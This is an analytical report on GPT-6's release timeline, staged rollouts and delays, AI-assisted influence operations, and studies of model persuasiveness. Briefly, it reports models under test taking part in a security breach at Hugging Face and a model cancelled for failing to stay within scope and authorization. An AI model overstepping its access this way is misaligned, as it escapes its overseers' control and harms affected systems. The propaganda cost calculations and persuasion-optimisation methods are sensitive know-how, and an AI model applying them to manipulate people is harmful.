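OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first GPT-6 model, on 3 September 2026, almost 13 months after GPT-5 and several months sooner than forecasters had expected. GPT-5 had arrived almost a year later than the 2023 forecast predicted.

### A forecast by 16 people

Two weeks after GPT-5's launch, the Metaculus user exmateriae (2025) posted the question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, set to close on 1 January 2029. Few people answered it. Metaculus (2024) listed 15 forecasters for it in September 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) listed 16 in October, and the older GPT-5 question by H559 (2023) listed 17 in November.

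| Date of forecast | Forecasters | 25% point | Median | 75% point | Astra's release compared with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 11 November 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 29 January 2028 | 245 days earlier |
| October 2025 | 16 | 26 September 2026 | 9 March 2027 | 15 December 2027 | 187 days earlier |
| November 2025 | 17 | 27 October 2026 | 27 May 2027 | 16 November 2027 | 266 days earlier |

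Astra came out before the 25% point in all three rows, by 23 days in the closest case. This counts as one miss, because the rows are snapshots of a single forecast, probably by much the same people. The forecast had few participants, compared with more than 1,200 for GPT-5, so one newcomer or one change of mind can move the median by weeks. Between October and November, the median moved 79 days later while the number of forecasters rose by one.

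Two misses are too few to show that forecasters overcorrected after waiting so long for GPT-5. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will miss the interquartile range twice in a row a quarter of the time.

The forecasters also did better than they would have by averaging past gaps. The three earlier gaps between generations were about 15, 33 and 29 months, and their average would have put GPT-6 in late September 2027, more than a year too late. The Metaculus medians implied a gap of 19 to 22 months. The actual gap was shorter than any of the earlier three, if we count GPT-2 from its first announcement. This need not mean that OpenAI has permanently sped up, because even if nothing about the process has changed, there is a one-in-two chance that a fourth gap will fall outside the range of the first three.

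Whether the October forecast missed depends on what counts as the release. Only some organisations could use Astra on 3 September. Free users of ChatGPT first got a GPT-6 model on 8 October, which is within that forecast's interquartile range but still earlier than the ranges of the other two forecasts.

### Thirteen months and 17 points

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its capabilities index, the ECI, 17 points above GPT-5. GPT-5 had scored 24 points above GPT-4, but that gain took 29 months. The average gain rose from about 10 points a year to about 16.

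GPT-6's score looks more like a continuation of the faster progress that began in 2024 than a new acceleration. Epoch AI had estimated that the record score had been rising by 15.5 points a year since April 2024. A forecaster who extended that trend from GPT-5's score to September 2026 would have predicted GPT-6's score to within a point, but would have had no good way to predict its name or release date.

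NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model a "generational leap in capability" and said that in his personal view AGI had arrived. OpenAI's own documentation for Astra did not say it had. Astra's advance on the ECI equaled about a year's progress at the existing rate.

As with GPT-5, users received much of that progress in smaller releases before the whole number changed. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) mentions OpenAI models numbered 5.1 through 5.5. OpenAI then opened GPT-5.6 to the public eight weeks before it released Astra.

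### How long a lead lasts

Ten models held the record on the ECI between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, for a median of about two months each. The lead changed companies six times in those 29 months, though some of the changes fall within the margin of error. After the first year, no company stayed clearly ahead for long.

The companies were still releasing models in quick succession in late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the developers' announcements, lists eight models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 first. Google released three versions of Gemini 4, named Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

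The original Astra had fallen behind by then. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, cites an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, on which Fable 5.2 scored 64.6, Gemini 4 Carbon 60.0 and Astra 56.9. But in Anthropic's own results, Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%.

FutureSearch also estimated when OpenAI would release a model that people widely regard as a step change and that leads on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks.

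| OpenAI releases such a model by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 9% |
| 2027 | 46% |
| 2028 | 62% |
| 2030 | 75% |

These numbers are low mainly because competitors release models so often. OpenAI could make a much better model and still fail the test if Google released a stronger one three weeks later. The estimate for 2026 may also be out of date, because the analysis compares rival models with the original Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecast about what people "widely regard" as a step change will also be hard to settle.

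### Release in instalments

OpenAI announced GPT-5 and opened it to all ChatGPT users on the same day. GPT-6 reached them as several models over five weeks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the dates up to October. "Work" is the part of ChatGPT for longer office tasks and "Codex" is the part for programming. OpenAI keeps both separate from ordinary chat.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
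|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Users of Work and Codex, depending on their plan |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Users of Work and Codex on the Pro plan, then other paying users |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Paying users in ordinary chat, except on the cheapest plan |
| 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | Free users and those on the cheapest plan, in ordinary chat |
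| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Paying users of Work and Codex, except on the cheapest plan |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Users of Work and Codex |

OpenAI restricted access to Astra at first because of its hacking ability. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get it first and other paying customers later, but not free users or those on the cheapest plan.

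Astra has no clear release date for most subscribers. On launch day, OpenAI promised that they would have it "over the coming days", according to 9to5Mac. By 9 September some could use it through ChatGPT's voice feature, but OpenAI's release notes give no date by which all of them had it. Customers with access did not all have the same abilities, because OpenAI reserved its strongest hacking functions for a programme of trusted defenders.

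OpenAI announced "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" on 7 October, according to its list of releases. But free users got Luna, a cheaper model that had first appeared in late September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that Sol and Luna were trained by methods similar to Astra's, but similar training does not make the models equally capable. Someone who read that GPT-6 had launched in September and was free for everyone in October could easily think both reports were about the same model.

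For a propagandist who wants a lot of text, Luna's release may have mattered more than those of the more expensive models, provided its writing is good enough. Luna costs $0.50 per million tokens of output, a twentieth of GPT-5's price.

OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in stages that summer, giving it to selected partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. On 6 August it made a version called Luna the default for free users (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

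OpenAI made six launches between 9 July and 17 November, with a median interval of 22 days, counting the public release of GPT-5.6 and the first appearance of each later numbered model. Its best model improved less often than this. For example, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart.

### Old models disappear sooner

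OpenAI also removes models on a schedule. It plans to switch off GPT-5 for software developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. It will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, less than six months after its public release.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it generally retires models "two generations back", which frees computing capacity for newer ones. By whole numbers, GPT-5.6 is only one generation behind GPT-6.2, so OpenAI must be counting some decimal steps as generations too. This makes "generation" even less useful as a measure of progress.

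Some users TechRadar quotes wanted to keep the older model, and one called it "the last great writing model". But a few complaints on social media can't show that GPT-6 writes worse.

The retirements also make research harder to replicate. Goldstein and colleagues published 15 months after their workshop. A team that began an experiment on GPT-5 at its launch and took as long to publish would have published in November 2026, leaving other researchers about a month to repeat the experiment on the same model.

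### New causes of delay

OpenAI had chosen to hold back GPT-2 and GPT-4. In 2026 the US government also began to affect release dates, and developers paused training, withdrew models or cancelled them.

The government asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. OpenAI opened it to the public 13 days later, after what Gulf News describes as further testing and government approval.

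Claude Fable 5 was already on sale when Anthropic took it offline. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* reports that a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and that Anthropic, which employs many foreign nationals, suspended both models for all users.

OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer, after models it was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems and, by 17 November, had only recently resumed it after cutting off the systems' internet access.

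In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later.

Despite the cancellation, OpenAI released the other GPT-6.1 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so a forecast about "GPT-6.1" could have been right or wrong depending on which model the forecaster meant.

The delays of known length were short compared with the wait for GPT-5, and GPT-6 still arrived earlier than forecast. Altman said on launch day that Astra had taken "some extra time", so the forecasters' error might have been even larger without the extra safety work.

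Even short delays can matter to a forecaster when models come out every few weeks, and these delays were hard to predict from past releases. They are also likely to cluster, because a single security incident can lead a developer to pause training, its rivals to become more cautious and a government to ask for a review.

Government review may become a regular part of the schedule. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of up to 30 days for frontier models before developers give them to trusted partners. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, doubted that the system was voluntary in practice. OpenAI called its own arrangement temporary and argued that it should not become normal because it keeps useful tools from the public. If every model went through the full 30-day review, each would come out later,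 but the pace of releases could stay the same because the delay would be the same for each.

Pauses in training are harder to trace in the release dates, because a developer can keep releasing models it has already trained and the public may not be affected until months later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that the company must be willing to slow down or stop building larger systems when it is not confident enough in their safety. Forecasters of OpenAI's next model now have to estimate how likely such a slowdown or stop is.

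### Models that exist before the public can use them

Public release dates have never shown exactly when a capability first existed. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for seven months after training ended, but paying ChatGPT users could try its text functions on the day it came out. Release dates became a poorer guide to capabilities in 2026, because developers gave different customers different versions at different times and OpenAI cancelled one of its models.

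GPT-6.1 Astra is the simplest example. It existed in September, but a list of public releases goes directly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone using that list to date OpenAI's progress would find no new top model between 3 September and 17 November.

According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to approved organisations. Outsiders who test Fable may therefore conclude that the model can't do something it does for Mythos customers.

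OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra may also be evidence of an unreleased model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" could mean that an earlier model reached the threshold inside OpenAI, but it does not prove this.

FutureSearch reports that OpenAI has promoted an internal model, in training since 28 August, as doing much better than Astra on tests including the engineering benchmark BenchCAD 2.0. It also cites Anthropic's statement that it is holding back capabilities stronger than those of Fable 5.2. Outsiders can't test either claim, and both companies benefit from seeming to have something better in reserve. Still, they release stronger models so often that it would be surprising if neither had one in development.

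Which date to watch depends on who might misuse the model. A propagandist with an ordinary subscription can't use it until OpenAI releases it publicly, so the public release date is the right one for that kind of misuse. But OpenAI itself, its approved customers or a government with early access could misuse the model before then.

Forecasters will have little public information to use for their next forecast. On 1 December Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be "the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe", as PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported. He expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 but gave no release date.

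## Forecasts of AI-written influence operations and what happened

Release dates show when a propagandist could first use a model, but not how much the model helped. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 was released, Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Stanford University and CSET published a detailed account of how language models might change influence operations. The account drew on a two-day workshop with 30 experts in disinformation and machine learning.

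They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, familiar tactics would become cheaper, and new ones would appear, such as chatbots that try to persuade one person at a time. Messages would sound more as if a local had written them. They would also be harder to detect, because platforms often caught operations by spotting copied and pasted text.

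Goldstein and colleagues presented these as possibilities and gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them like a Metaculus forecast. Their firmest judgment, made with "high confidence", was that language models would be useful for influence operations. They also described the technology as it stood in 2022 and how it might improve.

| Area | State in 2022 | Possible change | By late 2026 |
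|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Hard to give a model a task and keep it on that task | Training models to follow instructions | Operators ask in Russian or Chinese and get posts in English |
| Reliability | Incoherent text and invented facts | Retraining on newer data | Fewer factual errors in OpenAI's own tests, but still some |
| Efficiency | Millions of dollars to build a model from scratch | Better hardware, software and engineering | GPT-6 Luna writes a million tokens for $0.50 |
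| New capabilities | Tweets and short news articles, but little extended dialogue | Larger models, training on measures of influence, links to other software | Real news outlets published articles that an Iranian operation had refined with ChatGPT |
| Access | No free online tool for producing state-of-the-art text at scale | A free, easy-to-use, state-of-the-art model | ChatGPT, from November 2022 |

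ChatGPT came out weeks before Goldstein and colleagues published, so a change they listed as possible had already largely happened. Their workshop met in October 2021, when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's leading language model, and their survey of existing models ended in September 2022.

ChatGPT did not perfectly fit the description given by Goldstein and colleagues, because the free version ran on GPT-3.5, and from March 2023 GPT-4 in ChatGPT cost $20 a month. But it removed the obstacle that concerned them, propagandists' need for some skill to get good text out of a model. They had seen the same thing happen with pictures, when invented faces became common in influence operations after websites began to offer them at a click. They doubted that propagandists would have used these faces as much without such a simple tool.

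Their description of the technology was therefore out of date within months, but their cost calculation has lasted better because it treats model quality as a variable.

### When AI drafting saves money

A worker who earns w an hour and writes L_h posts an hour costs w/L_h per post. Suppose a model drafts the posts instead and the worker only reviews them, at a rate of L_r drafts an hour. Each draft then costs w/L_r in wages plus c for computing. If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the worker has to review 1/p drafts on average to get one post. AI drafting is cheaper when

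(w/L_r + c) / p < w/L_h

Computing usually costs so little compared with wages that we can set c to zero. The wage then cancels out, which leaves the condition that Goldstein and colleagues give:

L_r / L_h > 1/p

If 20% of drafts are usable, the worker must review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. If 90% are usable, reviewing only has to be about 11% faster than writing.

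By the same equation, if the worker reviews posts r times as fast as they write them, AI drafting reduces the cost of a post by a fraction 1 − 1/(rp).

| Usable drafts (p) | Review speed needed to break even | Saving if review is 5 times as fast as writing | Saving if it is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times writing speed | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 times | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 1.11 times | 78% | 89% |
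| 100% | Same as writing speed | 80% | 90% |

Most of the savings come from early improvements in the model. If reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one, raising the share of usable drafts from 20% to 50% saves 60% of the cost, but raising it from 90% to 100% saves only another two percentage points. A propagandist who already has a good model therefore gains little from a slightly better one, at least in writing costs.

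*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the cost of writing propaganda posts by hand and with a language model. Reports about Russian propaganda firms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gave an average of 44 cents per post. GPT-4 could write a 40-token post for about a quarter of a cent. Musser assumed that people review posts 2 to 10 times as fast as they write them, but this range is largely a guess because its ends come from studies of programmers.

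On these assumptions, AI drafting began to save money when about 25% of drafts were usable. It cut costs by about two-thirds when 75% were usable, and by up to 70% with a highly reliable model.

If a handwritten post costs 44 cents and reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one, each usable AI-written post costs 44 cents when 20% of drafts are usable, 9.8 cents when 90% are, and 8.8 cents when all are. Over ten million posts, raising the usable share from 20% to 90% saves about $3.4 million, and raising it from 90% to 100% saves about $100,000 more. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimated from the size of the files Twitter released that the accounts linked to Serbia had together posted more than that before December 2021, as had those linked to Saudi Arabia and those linked to Turkey.

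Cheaper models save even less. GPT-6 Luna costs 1/120 as much per token as GPT-4 did in 2023, but this lowers the cost of each post by only about a quarter of a cent, because nearly all the remaining cost is for the reviewer's time.

Removing the reviewer would bring the next large saving, cutting the cost of a post from about nine cents to a fraction of a cent. Whether a propagandist can do that depends on the aim. Musser thought the models available in 2023 might already work without review for campaigns of distraction, where the quality of each post hardly matters. One absurd post would do more harm to someone running a believable local persona.

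A propagandist may even prefer the older model. Musser imagined a choice between free ChatGPT, where 85% of outputs are usable, and the $20 version with GPT-4, where all are. If OpenAI detected and banned the user more than about once in 1,100 outputs, the free version would be cheaper, because each ban from the paid version would require a new subscription.

These calculations treat all usable posts as equally valuable, so they leave out any benefit from more persuasive text. They also leave out the cost of getting anyone to read the posts.

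### What operators did with ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had removed influence operations for the first time, as Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* lists five operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one by STOIC, an Israeli company. All five used AI alongside older methods, and none reached many people.

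OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Categories 1 and 2, the content stays largely within the operation's own accounts. In Category 3, it appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, and in Category 4, it has reached the mainstream media. OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to an operation that had apparently drawn public comment from politicians. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator.

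| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | Likely origin | Use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | China | Comments and images | No meaningful spread beyond their own activity | 1 and 2 |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russia | Social media posts, replies and logos | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
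| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | Iran | Refining articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Russia | Mainly internal reports, with some fake letters and audio scripts | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

The June campaigns come closest to what people feared in 2023, which was AI writing posts attributed to invented citizens. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that operators in the other campaign criticised American tariffs and told ChatGPT to leave China's leader,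 Xi Jinping, out of the results.

CyberScoop noted that OpenAI is not a neutral party, since it has been raising money to build data centres. But OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to data centres, and it would probably have given higher ratings if it had wanted to exaggerate the threat.

The International Burke Institute presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website and to hide signs that they spoke Russian. They did not use it for the website's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of those and found that 34 had been copied from other publications, sometimes with the wrong author credited.

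Fortune (2026) confirmed part of this account by contacting an author on the institute's list, who had not known that the institute was using her name. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. But UNICEF had denied a partnership that the institute's website still advertised, and CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the institute's reply did not address this denial.

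The operators behind Dark Clark also ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, but this one had real employees in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the employees interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation. They produced most of the centre's original content, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* notes that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports.

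Those internal reports are poor evidence of success. The operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries to take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that reports on the campaigns' results used misleading calculations. OpenAI could not confirm all the operators' claims.

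Among the operations in the table, those in which ChatGPT wrote most of the public text spread least, and the one that spread furthest relied mostly on people. This does not show that AI text makes a campaign spread less, because an organisation that can pay staff in several countries probably has other advantages too.

In its June and August accounts, OpenAI refers to ChatGPT or "our models" without naming a version, so readers can't use these cases to compare what operators achieved with GPT-4 and with GPT-5.

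### Which expectations held

Goldstein and colleagues were right that propagandists would find language models useful. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* describes a pattern across OpenAI's reports in which operators add AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes some clerical uses in the June case, where operators used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames and polish work reports.

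The expectation about hired firms also has some support. Besides STOIC, a Russian operation called Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company, and OpenAI thought the Iranian articles were consistent with a hired commercial operator. But governments were already turning to such firms before they had good language models, so AI may not be the cause.

There is less evidence that tactics have changed. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence of new tactics", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*. Eight months later it described one apparently new tactic, using fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, although a person could have written those messages.

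OpenAI's cases also cannot show whether cheap text attracted more propagandists, because nobody knows how many of these groups would have run a campaign without ChatGPT. Several worked for or appeared to favour governments with a long record of propaganda.

The prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to detect was partly right. Operators can now avoid repeated text and foreign-sounding phrases, and some remove dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT. But a company that runs a model can see what its users ask for. OpenAI investigated some AI-generated posts and found the whole Burke Institute operation behind them. One of the clearest signs of the operation's origin was an article that was not written with OpenAI's models. It called Germany's governing coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

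### Distribution and demand

Many researchers doubted from the start that propagandists were limited by a shortage of text. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that a campaign's success depends partly on its resources and its ability to reach its target. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of false accounts often costs more than writing what they post.

If writing takes up a quarter of a campaign's budget, a model that cuts the cost of writing by 80% reduces the whole budget by 20%, and even free, perfect text would reduce it by only 25%. The rest of the budget goes to accounts, websites, staff and efforts to get noticed.

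OpenAI's cases fit this argument. The company has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024, and those that reached traditional media tended to have larger audiences than those that stayed on social media, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*.

Comparisons within a single operation are more useful, because the same people had access to the same tools. The Iranian group's articles reached Category 4, while its comments reached only Category 2. In an earlier Chinese operation, Sponsored Discontent, posts attacking the dissident Cai Xia got minimal engagement, but the operators placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media. OpenAI thought they might have paid for publication, and rated the operation Category 4.

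Part of this difference arises because the scale gives a higher rating to anything that appears in mainstream media. OpenAI could not measure how many people read the Latin American articles. A small news website may have fewer readers than a popular social media account, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that more people were reached.

Demand also limits these operations. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 American election in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. Another study they cite compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Better writing alone would not have brought the agency's posts to other people, although it might have affected those who read them.

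Propaganda can still work when it spreads widely for long enough. In the 1980s, without language models, the Soviet Union spread the story that the American government had created HIV in a laboratory. It needed other people to repeat the claim. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed it.

### Personal conversation and automated accounts

A chatbot both writes and delivers its messages, whereas the argument from distribution assumes that these are separate jobs. Burtell and Woodside point out that a company can't film a separate celebrity advertisement for every customer, but a chatbot can adapt its message to each user. They imagine a virtual companion that asks a user about a political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates.

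They also argue that automation could supply large numbers of impersonators at low cost. People tend to adopt the views of those around them, so a fake crowd might change minds even if none of its posts was persuasive.

Some operators have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) mentions complex efforts to analyse and reply to social media posts. The Burke Institute's operators generated replies to real users on the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. In June 2026 operators asked ChatGPT for code to help manage accounts on several platforms. As far as OpenAI could tell, none of this brought the campaigns a large audience.

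Automated accounts also still require other resources. A language model can give a thousand personas different voices, but each persona needs an account that the platform does not remove and that real people notice. OpenAI described one Chinese effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). It involved thousands of fake accounts (MLex, *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM*, 2026), and an operation of that size evidently still took substantial resources despite the use of AI.

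Influence through private conversation is harder to judge because it leaves no public trail. The Breakout Scale tracks content as it spreads, so a chatbot that persuaded 10,000 people one at a time could get the lowest rating. When OpenAI reviewed an operation called Vague Focus, it put the public part at the low end of Category 2 but lacked the evidence to assess the operators' covert approaches to people.

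The record therefore supports the argument from distribution for public posts and articles, but it provides little evidence about private chats. Experiments are needed to measure how well a model persuades in conversation.

### Operations that nobody has found

Goldstein and colleagues warned that lists of known operations are probably undercounts, because propagandists try to stay hidden. The operations that get caught are also not a random sample. OpenAI can see operators who use its models, including some whose posts almost nobody read. It sees much less of those who use other companies' models, and it cannot see what a propagandist types into an open-weight model on a private computer.

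Operators switch between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI banned accounts behind Stop News and wrote about the operation in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the same group had returned and used other companies' AI to make videos.

Musser's calculations help explain why bans don't stop such groups. He assumed that a worker needs half an hour to two hours to get around a ban, which costs about $7 on average. If propagandists can download a model 90% as good as the one they lost, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. But Musser did not count the damage to propagandists when a company uses what it has seen to expose their whole operation, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute.

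Dark Clark depended mostly on human writers, and OpenAI's investigators may also have become better at tracing activity outside ChatGPT. The rise from five obscure operations in 2024 to a Category 5 rating in 2026 therefore cannot be attributed to better models.

Influence operations also take time to discover. The Iranian group's articles had been appearing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced its bans. If an operation that began with GPT-6 in September 2026 stays hidden for as long, the public will not hear of it until December 2027.

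## Whether newer models persuade better

A test of whether newer models persuade better should change only the model and keep the audience, issues and instructions the same. Few studies do this. Many instead compare a model with human persuaders, but a model can beat people without being better than the model before it.

### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, compared 24 models of very different sizes. They gave all the open-weight models the same post-training, so that size would be the main difference between them. Each of the 24 models wrote arguments of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 adults in the United States read a message by a model, a message by a human researcher or no message, then said how far they agreed with the policy.

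Larger models persuaded better, but with steeply diminishing returns:

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion)

The effect is in percentage points, N is the number of parameters, and 37.9 billion is the size of an average model in the study. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters.

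In direct comparisons, two of the best models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI had not published the sizes of their models, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The results were much the same when they assumed a trillion or more.

The researchers then looked for the reason larger models did better. They scored the messages for length, readability, moral and emotional language, and "task completion", meaning whether they were coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion, and once the researchers controlled for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. This may also explain why ChatGPT wrote more effective targeted political messages than GPT-3 in an earlier experiment, cited in the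 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), since ChatGPT is much better at following instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected persuasion by single messages to level off at about 12 points, because the best models already had perfect scores for task completion. They had not planned the analysis of task completion in advance, and they had not trained any model to persuade. Their ceiling applies only to text people read once, while a chatbot can answer objections.

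### Size and post-training in conversation

A year later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested persuasion in conversation (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes.

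Conversation made a large difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

The researchers measured scale by training compute. To isolate its effect, they gave a set of open-weight models the same post-training on ordinary conversations. They also tested models as developers had released them, each with its own undisclosed post-training.

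| Models | Gain from ten times the compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identically tuned | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own versions | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All together | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when all were tuned identically. There was no reliable effect of scale among developers' own versions, although the interval is wide enough to include a gain as large as the one in the first row.

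In developers' own models, scale and post-training change together, and outsiders can't separate their effects because they don't know what the developer did. A larger model may persuade less well even though its size helped, because its post-training made it briefer or more cautious. Results for four models in the third experiment show how much this can matter.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
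|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

Grok 3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the March version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same scale, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Based on the estimate for all models together, a developer would need more than 100 times the compute to get the same gain from scale.

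Among the three OpenAI models in the table, each newer model is more persuasive. This is some evidence that newer models persuade better, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The biggest improvement came in an update that kept the name GPT-4o, so someone tracking only new model names would have missed it.

The estimate for all models together implies that the 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would by itself have added roughly 2.9 points, and the threefold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 only about 0.8. If GPT-5 was much more persuasive than GPT-4, post-training was probably the reason.

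### Training and prompting a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a separate model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

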